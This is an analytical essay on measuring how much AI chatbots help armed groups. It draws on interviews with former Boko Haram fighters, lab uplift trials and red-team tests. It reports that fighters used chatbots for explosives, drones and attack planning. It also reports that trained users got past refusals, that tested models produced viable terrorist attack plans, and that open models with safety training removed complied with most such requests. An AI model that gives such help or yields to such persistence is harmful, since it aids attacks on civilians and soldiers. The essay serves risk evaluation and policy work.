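# Measuring How Much AI Helps Armed Groups: Evidence from Former Fighters

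## What uplift means and why researchers ask former fighters about it

In AI safety, uplift is the difference between what a person or group can do with access to an AI system and what they could do without it. AI developers and governments use it when trying to judge how dangerous a model would be if misused. The same chatbot may help a beginner make a bomb but add nothing to the abilities of an experienced bomb-maker, so an uplift figure applies only to particular people doing a particular task with a particular model.

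Until recently, most of the evidence came from tests of the models and from laboratory trials with volunteers, often in biology. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published a study of how Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria, uses AI chatbots. The study is based on face-to-face interviews with people including 27 former members of the group. HSToday covered it in *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

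### Uplift as a comparison

Researchers compare p1, the chance of success with AI, with p0, the chance the same people would have had without it. They express the comparison as a ratio, p1/p0, or as a difference, p1 − p0.

In an invented example, two groups try to repair captured vehicles. The first has no mechanic. It succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts without AI and 10 of 100 with it, so its ratio is 0.10/0.02 = 5 and its difference is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The second group has good mechanics and goes from 50 in 100 to 70 in 100. Its ratio is only 1.4, but its difference is 20 points. Over 100 attempts, AI helps the first group repair 8 more vehicles and the second group 20 more, even though the first group's ratio is higher.

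Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio. They divide the performance of people working with AI by the performance of people working without it. The result has no units, so researchers can compare it with results from quite different tasks. When p0 is zero, the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has turned someone incapable into a threat, and want it to trigger the highest level of scrutiny. The flag is a sensible alarm, but the measurement behind it is unreliable because a small trial can record zero by chance. If each of 20 people in a comparison group has a one-in-ten chance of success, there is about a one-in-eight chance that all 20 will fail. The difference between the two groups stays finite even when p0 is zero. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body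 of AI developers, describes uplift studies in terms of this difference in its brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

Neither formula measures everything AI might do for an attacker. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, call the ratio of success probabilities "efficacy uplift". They distinguish it from "volume uplift", growth in the number of attackers and attempts, and "target uplift", the ability to go after larger and better defended victims. Suppose a group makes 10 attempts a year, each with a one-in-five chance of success, so it succeeds about twice. If AI saves it enough time to make 15 attempts at the same odds, it succeeds about three times, and the harm grows by half even though p1/p0 is still 1.

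Estimating p0 is harder because it describes what would have happened had the group not used AI, which nobody can observe directly for a group that did. An armed group without AI still has search engines, manuals and older members who have done the job before. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want people in the comparison group to have the ordinary tools they would have in real life, since taking those away would lower p0 and make the AI look more useful than it is.

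Organisations also use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has used the term for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one version of a model to the next, with no human in the comparison. The word also suggests a gain, though the measured effect of AI access can be zero or negative.

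### Use, satisfaction and willingness to answer

Heavy use of a chatbot is weak evidence of uplift. Fighters might consult one every day about things they already did well, in which case p1 equals p0. The chatbot might still save them an hour each time, which matters, but researchers would detect that only if they measured time as well as success. Satisfaction is no better as evidence, because users can like an answer that changed nothing or dislike one that prevented a serious mistake.

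People most often confuse uplift with a model's willingness to answer. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and "red teams", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, try to get past the refusals. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises stop once harmful content appears, so they don't show whether anyone could act on the content or could have found it with a web search. A weak model may answer every dangerous question but answer badly. An attacker may also get help with engine trouble or a translation from a capable model that refuses any request mentioning an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's brief makes a related distinction between tests of the most a model can do before its developer adds safeguards and tests of what users can still get out of it afterwards.

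### What the three kinds of evidence observe

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or requests that evaluators use to score AI models. It measures only the model's answers. The test has no user, so it has no p1 or p0 and can at most suggest that uplift is possible. But evaluators can rerun it cheaply on every new model.

In a laboratory uplift study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, then compare how the two groups do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives an example in which novices simulate a core sequence of steps from a biological attack, with and without access to a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, notes that models are nearing the maximum scores on many benchmarks and that uplift studies can offer harder tests that are closer to the real risk. Vaccaro and colleagues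 would add a third condition in which the AI works alone. Without it, researchers might credit a human working with AI for a result that the model produced alone and the person merely passed along.

Field evidence comes from people who did, or tried to do, the thing in question. It includes chat logs, court records, seized devices and testimony. The users, motives and obstacles are real, and some of the records may show how an operation turned out. Field evidence nearly always lacks a comparison group. It shows what happened with AI, so someone has to estimate p0 from memory, from the group's earlier record or from similar groups that had no AI.

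### Construct, internal and external validity

Social scientists have long had terms for the ways in which a study can mislead, and researchers now apply them to AI.

A study has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks, including one that appears to fail this test. BBQ is meant to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do, so a model that does well on it may just be good at reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and reports shortcomings of this kind in nearly every paper. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) audits HarmBench, which scores models on whether they refuse harmful requests, and starts from the point that such a score is meaningful only if "harmful refusal" exists as a single trait. Even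 if it does, the trait is willingness to answer, so a refusal score would not be a valid measure of uplift however well the benchmark measures refusal.

Internal validity is about whether a study correctly identifies what caused an effect. If an armed group starts using chatbots in the same year that it gains experienced foreign instructors, and its attacks then improve, the improvement could be due to the chatbots or the instructors. Random assignment deals with this problem in a trial, at least as long as the comparison group doesn't use AI, because instructors, talent and luck should be spread about equally across the two groups.

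A result has external validity if it holds for other people and settings. Even if AI clearly helps biology students at a university bench, it may not help a self-taught man working in a shed with an unreliable generator. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and model. A well-run trial with a badly chosen outcome gives what the paper calls "a credible answer to the wrong question", because strength in one kind of validity doesn't make up for weakness in another.

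### The people whom trials cannot recruit

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCTs are randomised controlled trials), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked people who run uplift trials what goes wrong in those trials. They approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. Nearly all the interviewees worked at American institutions and only one came from an AI company, so developers' views are barely represented. The 16 studies the interviewees discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse.

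The interviews revealed nine problems, spread across every stage of a trial. At the design stage, researchers can test only a few of the routes an attacker might take, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. One interviewee worried that the tasks might not be realistic, in which case "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Choosing the comparison group is also difficult because so many everyday tools now include AI.

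Suitable participants are also hard to recruit, and those who sign up differ widely in their skill with AI. The interviewee from the AI company expected little uplift in a complete novice, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning.

Three more problems can arise while the trial is running. The developer may update the model without notice. People in the comparison group may use a chatbot anyway, or get tips from those who have one. Researchers also can't hide from volunteers that they are talking to an AI, so the volunteers' expectations of it affect the results. The last two problems limit how useful the published results are. Commercial or security secrecy can keep out basic details, such as whether participants had a day or a week. Results also go out of date quickly, and researchers have to recruit new participants to repeat a trial on the next model.

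For armed groups, recruitment is the most serious of the nine problems. Paskov and colleagues write that in many security studies, researchers cannot recruit the people of greatest interest at all. They recruit students, professionals and subject experts instead, whose motives, incentives and constraints are different. Trials cannot involve real attacks either, so participants work on substitute tasks.

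Paskov and colleagues place recruitment in the mildest of their three grades of difficulty, which covers problems familiar from other trials where the usual remedies are still largely adequate. That seems right for one of their examples, a study that used law students because practising lawyers cost too much, since a bigger budget would fix the problem. But the grade seems too mild for recruiting insurgents. Statisticians can give extra weight to participants who resemble the people of interest, but only if the sample contains some. A company that releases a product in stages could in principle compare users who have it with users who don't. Those users might even include militants, but the company would have to know who they were and how their operations went.

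It isn't clear whether testing students in place of fighters overstates or understates how much AI helps. Students probably have more schooling than most fighters and more practice with chatbots, which could make AI look more helpful than it would be for fighters. Fighters may have years of hands-on experience, which raises p0 and leaves less room for improvement. While a volunteer may have only an afternoon, fighters have months to fail and try again, as well as colleagues and a strong motive.

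Former fighters could help fill this gap because they belonged to the population that the trials try to imitate. Someone who served both before and after the group started using chatbots can compare the two periods, though only from memory and without a separate comparison group. Juelich told the Washington Examiner, in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), that there had been "very little evidence on what was happening on the ground" because research had concentrated on what models could do in theory. In the same article, Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, describes the relevant information as scattered among AI companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers. She says of interviews like Juelich's, "Sitting alone, it's not perfect." Paskov and colleagues take a similar view of trials and want policy to rest on several studies with complementary designs.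 Testimony and trials are such different methods that agreement between them is more informative, though disagreement is also harder to interpret.

### Boko Haram, JAS and ISWAP

Boko Haram began with the followers of Mohamed Yusuf, a Salafi Muslim preacher in Maiduguri, the capital of Nigeria's Borno state. Crisis Group's *JAS vs. ISWAP* (2024) traces the name, roughly "Western education is illicit", to critics mocking him. Yusuf's followers rose against the state in 2009, and police shot him dead. His associate Abubakar Shekau rebuilt the movement as Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad, or JAS, which kidnapped 276 schoolgirls from Chibok in 2014. The next year Shekau pledged allegiance to the Islamic State, and the movement became Islamic State West Africa Province, or ISWAP. In 2016 senior figures who opposed him broke away and kept the ISWAP name and the Islamic State's recognition.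 Shekau went back to calling his faction JAS.

The factions differ most in how they treat civilians. JAS considers all civilians legitimate targets for plunder. ISWAP, which is more bureaucratic, taxes Muslims, runs its own courts and generally spares those who don't fight. In 2021, ISWAP overran Shekau's forest base and he blew himself up. JAS recovered under Bakura Doro and took most of the Lake Chad islands from ISWAP in 2023.

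JAS and ISWAP are still fighting each other. ADF's *Rival Terrorists in Battle for Control of Lake Chad Islands* (2026) cites a security analyst who said almost 200 ISWAP fighters were killed in one clash in November 2025. Like many publications, it uses "Boko Haram" for JAS alone. ISWAP has nonetheless become more prominent around the lake, according to a UN assessment summarised by Security Council Report (2026). The Africa Center (2026) recorded a 28 percent rise in deaths in the Lake Chad Basin over the previous year. Reuters' *Islamist fighters kill 10 soldiers in attack on northeast Nigeria army base* (2026) reports that suspected Boko Haram fighters killed at least 10 soldiers at a base in Borno in October 2026.

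Much of what outsiders know about this war already comes from people who left it. Crisis Group repeatedly cites telephone interviews with former fighters, and it relies on former members for its statement that the factions have lost more men to each other since 2021 than to the region's armies. Several thousand fighters have quit since 2021, so researchers have many people to ask, but which faction those people left, and when, depends on the course of the war. JAS fighters surrendered in huge numbers in 2021 and 2022, when few ISWAP members did. In 2023 some ISWAP militants began to surrender, while very few fighters were still leaving JAS. The date of departure matters particularly for questions about AI, because a fighter who surrendered before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 may know a great deal about p0 but has no first-hand knowledge of p1.

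## The Boko Haram interviews published in 2026

On 10 July 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published Antonia Juelich's report, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. The title comes from a remark one former commander made to her. Until then, researchers had studied jihadist groups' use of AI mostly through traces in internet forums and Telegram groups, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Those traces pointed to propaganda, disinformation and recruitment, perhaps because that part of a group's work ends up online. Juelich's interviewees, by contrast, said that both factions of Boko Haram had brought in outsiders to train commanders on chatbots, had set up units to run the chatbots, and had used the answers in building bombs and planning attacks.

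### The 27 interviewees

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews in northeast Nigeria with 27 people who had left ISWAP or JAS. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement had ended in 2024. The Washington Examiner reports that the interviews lasted hours and covered who had introduced members to AI, how they used it in operations and what they did about safeguards.

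She found people willing to talk by working on the case for "almost a decade," and she told France 24 that it still took a lot of trust-building to get anyone to open up. Researchers often have no other way to reach people like these, but relying on trust limits what they can conclude, because former members who trust a researcher may differ from those who don't. Commanders and technicians were also the people most likely to have had access to a chatbot, so they were well placed to describe how the group used AI, but their accounts are poor evidence of how widely it did so. Even if all 27 had described an AI unit, that wouldn't show how many camps had one.

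The large wave of JAS surrenders came mostly before ChatGPT existed, so probably few former JAS members saw the group use AI. Most of the detailed stories that reached the press come from ISWAP.

Mohammed (2026) writes in *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* that the report rests "primarily" on the interviews. It may also draw on other material, but the findings that journalists quote are nearly all testimony. Dexter Ingram, who used to run the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, takes the study seriously. But in *The handler was the app*, he calls it "field testimony, not server logs" and says it contains no forensic evidence and no proof that the fighters became measurably more lethal.

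A researcher with only testimony can check whether a person tells the same story at a second interview and whether other people tell it too. Agreement is stronger evidence when the witnesses had little chance to confer. Two ISWAP commanders who attended the same training session may have discussed it many times since, but ISWAP and JAS were at war with each other. Former members of both described outside trainers and dedicated AI units, so those two findings are among the better supported in the study, although people from rival factions can also meet and swap stories once they have left. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University who has studied jihadist use of AI, told France 24 that the interviews fitted what his own research had begun to uncover.

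Interviews like these also put people at risk. Someone who explains how his unit built bombs is admitting to serious crimes, and he may have as much to fear from former comrades as from prosecutors. Press reports identify the interviewees by rank and faction, or by a single name such as "Munzir", the former ISWAP commander who described the motorcycles and the trenches. This protects them but makes it harder for other researchers to find and re-interview them. Publishing enough detail for experts to check an account may also let another group copy the methods it describes.

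People who have surrendered may also have reasons to say what their listeners want to hear, especially where the state runs programmes for them.

### When the interviews took place and which years they cover

Press accounts give conflicting dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 puts the last of them in mid-2025. But Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published in Lawfare on 2 December, says she conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026. The Washington Examiner agrees, dating them to 2025 and 2026. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, wrote in July that the interviews had taken place over the past year, which also agrees with Juelich's dates.

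Juelich's own dates for the interviews should stand. The other dates probably come from confusing the interviews with the events people described in them. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which carries Juelich's interview with the news agency AFP, reports that the period of AI use ran from 2023 through 2024 and that one former militant could speak about 2025. Small Wars Journal gives almost exactly the same span for the interviews. Chow reports that the group was using AI "as recently as mid-2025", which is when France 24 says the interviews ended.

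Most of the evidence is about 2024, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. An interviewee who spoke in early 2026 about a training session in 2023 was recalling something from more than two years earlier. After that long, people can remember attending a session, but they may not remember which chatbot produced a particular answer or whether attacks went better before or after they started using it. The former commander who described one of the training sessions to Juelich could date it only to 2023 or 2024.

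The evidence for 2025 is thinner still. HSToday reports training sessions between 2023 and 2025, but if only one of the 27 interviewees could speak about AI use in 2025, the evidence for sessions that year presumably comes from that person, or from what others heard after leaving the group.

Juelich told Chow that terrorist use of AI is "very much a current national security problem". That is a reasonable inference, since a group that had created units and paid for subscriptions is unlikely to have dropped them. But her interviewees could say very little about what either faction was doing when the report appeared, and the chatbots most of them knew were roughly two years old by then.

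### Foreign trainers and AI units

The best description of the training comes from the former commander in Chow's article. He described dozens of Boko Haram members crowded into a room with a big screen while outsiders, whom they called "the white guys", taught them to use chatbots. The laptops came with encryption software and tools for hiding a user's location. It was the first time he had seen OpenAI's logo. His testimony is first-hand, and the logo is a small detail that someone who was there might remember.

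The trainers' identities are less certain. The commander knew them by a nickname, and Chow says only that they were "likely" part of the Islamic State's network. HSToday says more firmly that foreign operatives held repeated sessions for ISWAP, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. According to ASIS International, Islamic State members also taught online, starting in about 2023, and supplied laptops, paid subscriptions and advice for several years. JAS got its training through other jihadist contacts.

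Juelich also argues in the report that similar training "has likely reached other affiliates" of the Islamic State. This is an inference from how the organisation passes technical skills between its branches, not something the interviewees witnessed. It is plausible because weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics have long spread through the same channels.

Back in the camps, each faction had its own AI teams of between 5 and 20 people. They worked behind the front line, where they asked chatbots questions, turned the output into advice for the chain of command and trained commanders. They also managed the accounts and subscriptions, with help from Islamic State contacts abroad. The factions staffed these teams with trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists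 turn to AI*, which reposts an article from The New Humanitarian.

Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves. They passed questions to a commander or the AI team and received answers. Leaders limited access to certain ranks so they could oversee it, according to Small Wars Journal, and they put "significant value" on the technology.

These rules determine how much each interviewee could have known. A member of an AI team who typed a question saw what the chatbot produced and whether it refused, and perhaps learned whether the answer was news to the bomb-maker sitting next to him. A commander who sent the question up knew what advice came back and whether it seemed to work, but couldn't easily tell how much of it came from the chatbot and how much from the bomb-maker. A fighter further down saw that his orders had changed and may have heard that AI was the reason. All three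 could truthfully tell a researcher that the group had used AI to plan attacks, but only the first would have seen it himself.

The pronouns in the published quotations sometimes suggest whether a speaker used AI himself or is describing what others did. One former member said that whenever "they" were unsure of something, "they would ask the AI", which sounds like a description of other people. Another, talking about a device that had become more powerful, said "they studied it" and, in the next sentence, "AI told us". He may have been present or may have learned of it afterwards. Pronouns are weak evidence, especially if the quotations were interpreted or translated. A transcript that recorded who typed each question would be far more useful.

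### What the factions used AI for

Interviewees named six tools: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Meta AI and the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The factions used them for weapons, tactics, logistics, security and other needs as they arose. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that members had understood AI as "a general-purpose technology" for any kind of question, and she compares it to an operational assistant.

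Before attacks, members asked chatbots about weapons. They used the answers to identify captured military equipment, find the cause of faults, and learn to use and maintain specialised firearms they had stolen. A former JAS commander said that advice from AI had "made the explosion heavier", according to eNCA. AFP reports that members used chatbots to introduce new types of explosive device and improve old ones. Some former members said they had used AI to make better armed drones, and ASIS International reports that they designed bombs to reduce casualties among their own fighters.

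The quotations about explosives are hard to assess because a commander can see that one blast is bigger than another but can't easily tell why. The AI teams included bomb-makers who were presumably learning from experience at the same time, which could also explain a bigger blast. The JAS commander may have seen the size of the explosion himself, but he is probably repeating what the technical people told him about its cause.

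Former members said the group used AI for advice on adjusting tactics during operations. Press coverage gives less detail on this than on the other findings, and it's unclear how it worked if only trained people behind the lines could use the tools. A commander might have sent a question back and waited for the reply, which would suit a siege lasting several hours better than a short raid.

After attacks, the groups used AI to review what had gone wrong. In the clearest example, a former fighter said his group had once sent 200 men on an operation because it had the numbers, and 60 of them died. "With the help of AI," he said, they learned that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* attributes this lesson to a former member of ISWAP. He was well placed to know about the losses and the change in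 numbers, but his account is weaker evidence that AI caused the change. Losing 60 of 200 men is a strong reason to try something else, and commanders could have reached the same conclusion without a chatbot. His testimony doesn't show whether they would have reached it later, after losing more people.

Jihadists had long had the internet and experienced commanders, both their own and from abroad. Juelich told AFP that AI added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. One recently demobilised fighter said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." That is his opinion of AI's usefulness, and he could be sincere but wrong.

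Interviewees said the chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives or attack planning, but that trained users could get past the refusals. One commander described the refusals as manageable. The commander HSToday quotes on the subject was talking about "boys" with extensive training, so he too may have been describing other people's work.

Press accounts differ on how much interest the interviewees showed in mass-casualty weapons. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Juelich writes that some former members said the group "had previously considered" such weapons, and that its use of AI "remains conventional". HSToday reports that some interviewees expressed openness to them. Chow's article says terrorists "expressed enthusiasm" for using AI to help develop them. The first account should be the most reliable because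 it gives Juelich's own wording. Her interviewees were enthusiastic about AI, and some recalled past interest in mass-casualty weapons, but neither is a report that anyone had asked a chatbot for help with one.

### The motorcycles and the trenches

Several press accounts retell one story from the interviews. The Nigerian army had dug trenches around its bases, and ISWAP fighters attacked on motorcycles. In Ingram's retelling, the fighters rode into the trenches at speed and died there.

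Then some of them saw a film in which a motorcycle jumped over a bridge. "We used AI to learn how to do this," the former ISWAP member said. According to Ingram, a commander told a chatbot which motorcycles the group had and how far they needed to jump, and received a series of steps. Mechanics tuned the motorcycles for acceleration. The riders dug their own practice trenches and filled them with broken glass and fire.

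The Decoder reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. If those 26 were all the riders, nearly 70 percent died before the attack began. The survivors kept practising until they were ready. "The next time we attacked, we could jump," the former member said. Ingram writes that they took the base.

Judging from the coverage, this whole account appears to come from Munzir, the former ISWAP commander. He says "we" throughout, so he probably witnessed at least some of it, though the quotations don't establish whether he asked the chatbot himself. The quotation in eNCA ends with the jump over the trench, and only Ingram's version has the fighters capturing the base. None of the three retellings gives the name of the base or the date of the attack. With those details, someone could look for the attack in army statements or local news, where a motorcycle charge over a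 trench should have attracted attention.

Even if every detail is true, the idea came from a film, and the group supplied the mechanics, the practice ground and a willingness to lose 18 people. The chatbot contributed a set of instructions. The instructions may have made the jump work, or the riders may have learned mostly by crashing, which would make the episode weak evidence for accuracy over trial and error. Nobody knows how many riders would have cleared the trench if the same group had practised for the same number of weeks without the instructions.

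Asking how to jump a motorcycle over a gap isn't harmful on its face, and a stunt rider might ask the same question. A company could refuse the request only if it knew who was asking. Juelich accepts this but told AFP that explosives are different: "that's where safeguards should kick in, and they haven't."

### Whether AI made new attacks possible

According to HSToday, the study doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, and Juelich doesn't claim in it that AI enabled attacks "that would otherwise not have been possible". However, ASIS International quotes a line from the report that seems to make that claim: several parallel improvements "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks", which "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone."

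The conflict is smaller in context, because the surrounding passage describes how gains in different areas can build on one another. Better recruitment could bring in people who know about aviation, they could speed up the gathering of intelligence on airport security, and that could help with buying drone parts and communicating securely during an operation. The line compares having several of these improvements with having just one, rather than having AI with not having it. A group might get the same combination by hiring an engineer and recruiting a few experienced planners, which would make the attack possible without AI.

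ASIS International doesn't connect the line to any interviewee or specific attack. The line reads as a general argument about what could happen when modest gains add up, and the argument is reasonable. But the word "enabled" is a poor fit because it suggests that such attacks took place and that AI caused them. Readers who see only the quotation could easily think that former fighters had told Juelich this.

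So HSToday describes the study's claims more accurately. Uplift depends on whether p1, the chance of success with AI, is higher than p0, the chance without it. Juelich's interviewees suggest that p1 may have been higher than p0, but not that p0 was zero. ASIS International describes the findings as indicating uplift, while Small Wars Journal more cautiously says that AI "may only provide an uplift" in attack planning and troubleshooting for now. Both statements need a comparison that Juelich didn't set out to make.

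### What the companies said

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its policies prohibit terrorist and violent extremist activity and that it designs its systems to refuse requests for help with weapons or violence. It said that when it detects misuse, it can disable the account, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic said it uses automated safeguards, teams that track threats, and outside partners. A spokesperson said the safeguards cover attack planning and explosives and that "no single company can counter these threats alone."

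In the printed replies, the two companies describe what they do in general. Neither disputes the interviews or says whether it looked for the accounts that the interviewees described. The article includes no reply from Google, Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responded, but it discussed monitoring AI developments and strengthening cyber defences, which has little relevance to bombings in Borno.

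On the day the report came out, AI companies told The New York Times that their safety measures had improved significantly since 2024, according to ASIS International. This is a fair objection, and Juelich concedes part of it. According to HSToday, the study doesn't assess whether the approaches that worked then would work against the latest safeguards. Her findings show that safeguards failed against organised users in the period the former members could describe, but they can't show that the same users would succeed today.

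ASIS International calls the claimed improvement debatable, citing three findings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that the companies' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in March 2026 that chatbots could be manipulated into giving information useful for mass shootings and other attacks. Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies against terrorist use of the internet, found that models fully refused only 57 percent of requests based on real terrorism cases.

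The last of these is the most useful because it tested what models do. According to Ingram, Tech Against Terrorism put roughly 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only around a third of requests about some other categories of weapon. Anthropic's Claude was among the safest, while two models from the French company Mistral were among the worst. The test used single requests in English and covered 26 of 151 possible uses, so a patient user could presumably get more out of the models than the test did. It launched only in July 2026, so there is no earlier run to show whether safeguards have got better or worse since 2024. The company with the best scores could well have improved a great deal while the average stayed poor.

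Tech Against Terrorism also says that a third of the responses gave "usable uplift" beyond what a search engine offers. Nobody tried to act on those responses, so the figure measures only what the models provided. The same is true of a more recent test by the US Government Accountability Office, which Juelich cites at the start of her December article. On 18 November 2026 the office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. That is good evidence that safeguards on the best-known chatbots still sometimes fail, two years after most of the events in the interviews, but it doesn't show that a former ISWAP commander would have found the plans better than his own.

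When AFP raised the possibility that safeguards had changed since the fighters left, Juelich said she was "worried about the trajectory", with terrorist groups embracing AI while safeguards remain too weak. She told the Washington Examiner that strong protection at one company is welcome but doesn't make society safer if others don't care: "We are only as strong as the weakest one." She wants developers to test their models against organised groups whose members coach one another and keep trying after a refusal, because her interviewees described groups working this way.

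Her weakest-link argument is strongest for ordinary questions that any decent chatbot can answer. The factions already used six chatbots, and Ingram reports that open models with their safety training removed complied with nearly every request in Tech Against Terrorism's test. The argument is less convincing for harder problems, where a group would have to settle for worse answers from a weaker model if the most capable ones refused. How much worse would depend on the task, and the interviews contain little about which questions the groups asked each tool.

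The companies may be able to fill that gap if they kept records from 2023 and 2024. They could search for accounts in northeast Nigeria that fit the description, although this would be difficult because the trainers used software to hide their location. Rebecca Hersman, the national security expert, has proposed a centre where companies and governments could compare such records privately.

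## Laboratory studies of what chatbots add

The former fighters could tell Juelich what their groups had done with chatbots, but none of them saw the same attacks tried without chatbots. Laboratory uplift studies make that comparison, but with volunteers and substitute tasks.

### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

The largest public trial in a physical laboratory ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of this kind of laboratory work. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five harmless tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that causes no disease, and measuring RNA. The trial is relevant to biological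 weapons because the tasks together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbot group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results for the internet-only group. Four people in that group later reported occasionally using AI to study, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

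Nobody taught the participants the techniques. They received a goal for each task and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was whether a participant finished the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

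Chatbots seemed to help people grow cells. In the chatbot group 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. Counting only the people who stay can bias a trial if AI affects who leaves, but this is less of a worry here because 64 stayed in each group. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days earlier. However, Hong and colleagues tested each task separately without adjusting for the number of tests, and they tested only for a benefit, which makes the cut-off easier to reach, so the result for cells is suggestive at best.

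The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. More people in the chatbot group than in the comparison group completed each step, except the last step of the DNA task. The steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the fourth, so the researchers' statistical model is a better guide than a count of steps. Under that model, the probability that chatbots helped people get further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task.

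So AI probably helped novices get further without helping many more of them finish. How much that matters depends on what they could do with more than eight weeks. A group with months to spare might finish, unless it can't do the last steps.

### What an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 allows

So few people finished the central tasks that the trial provided little evidence about whether chatbots helped people finish them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without chatbots and 40 percent with them. Experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

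After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model to learn more from the same data. The model treats AI's effect on one task as a partial guide to its effect on the others, and it accounts for differences in participants' skill. Using this model, they estimated that new novices with chatbots would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a "typical" task of this kind as those without, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

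Suppose 20 in 100 novices could do such a task with the internet alone. The estimate with chatbots is about 28, with an interval from 15 to 52. At the low end, chatbots would waste people's time or mislead them. At the high end, they would more than double the number of people who can do the task. The estimated probability of some benefit is about 85 percent, which leaves roughly a one-in-seven chance that chatbots make no difference or do harm. The lack of a significant difference in this trial does not prove that there was no difference.

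Hong and colleagues emphasise the upper limit, which makes an average effect much above 2.6 times unlikely. This is probably the trial's most useful result because it counts against the largest feared effects, such as a tenfold increase, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. However, it relies on pooling results from five tasks. In the chat transcripts, the models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies for assembling DNA. If AI's usefulness varies that much between tasks, results from these five are weak evidence of how much it would help with another.

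The interval also covers only statistical uncertainty. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project or have the option of asking another person for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Boko Haram's AI units, whose members trained together and included experienced technicians, might benefit more from a chatbot than a student working alone. But the models in the trial were newer than those most of Juelich's interviewees could describe, so the fighters had weaker tools.

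### Novices answering biology questions

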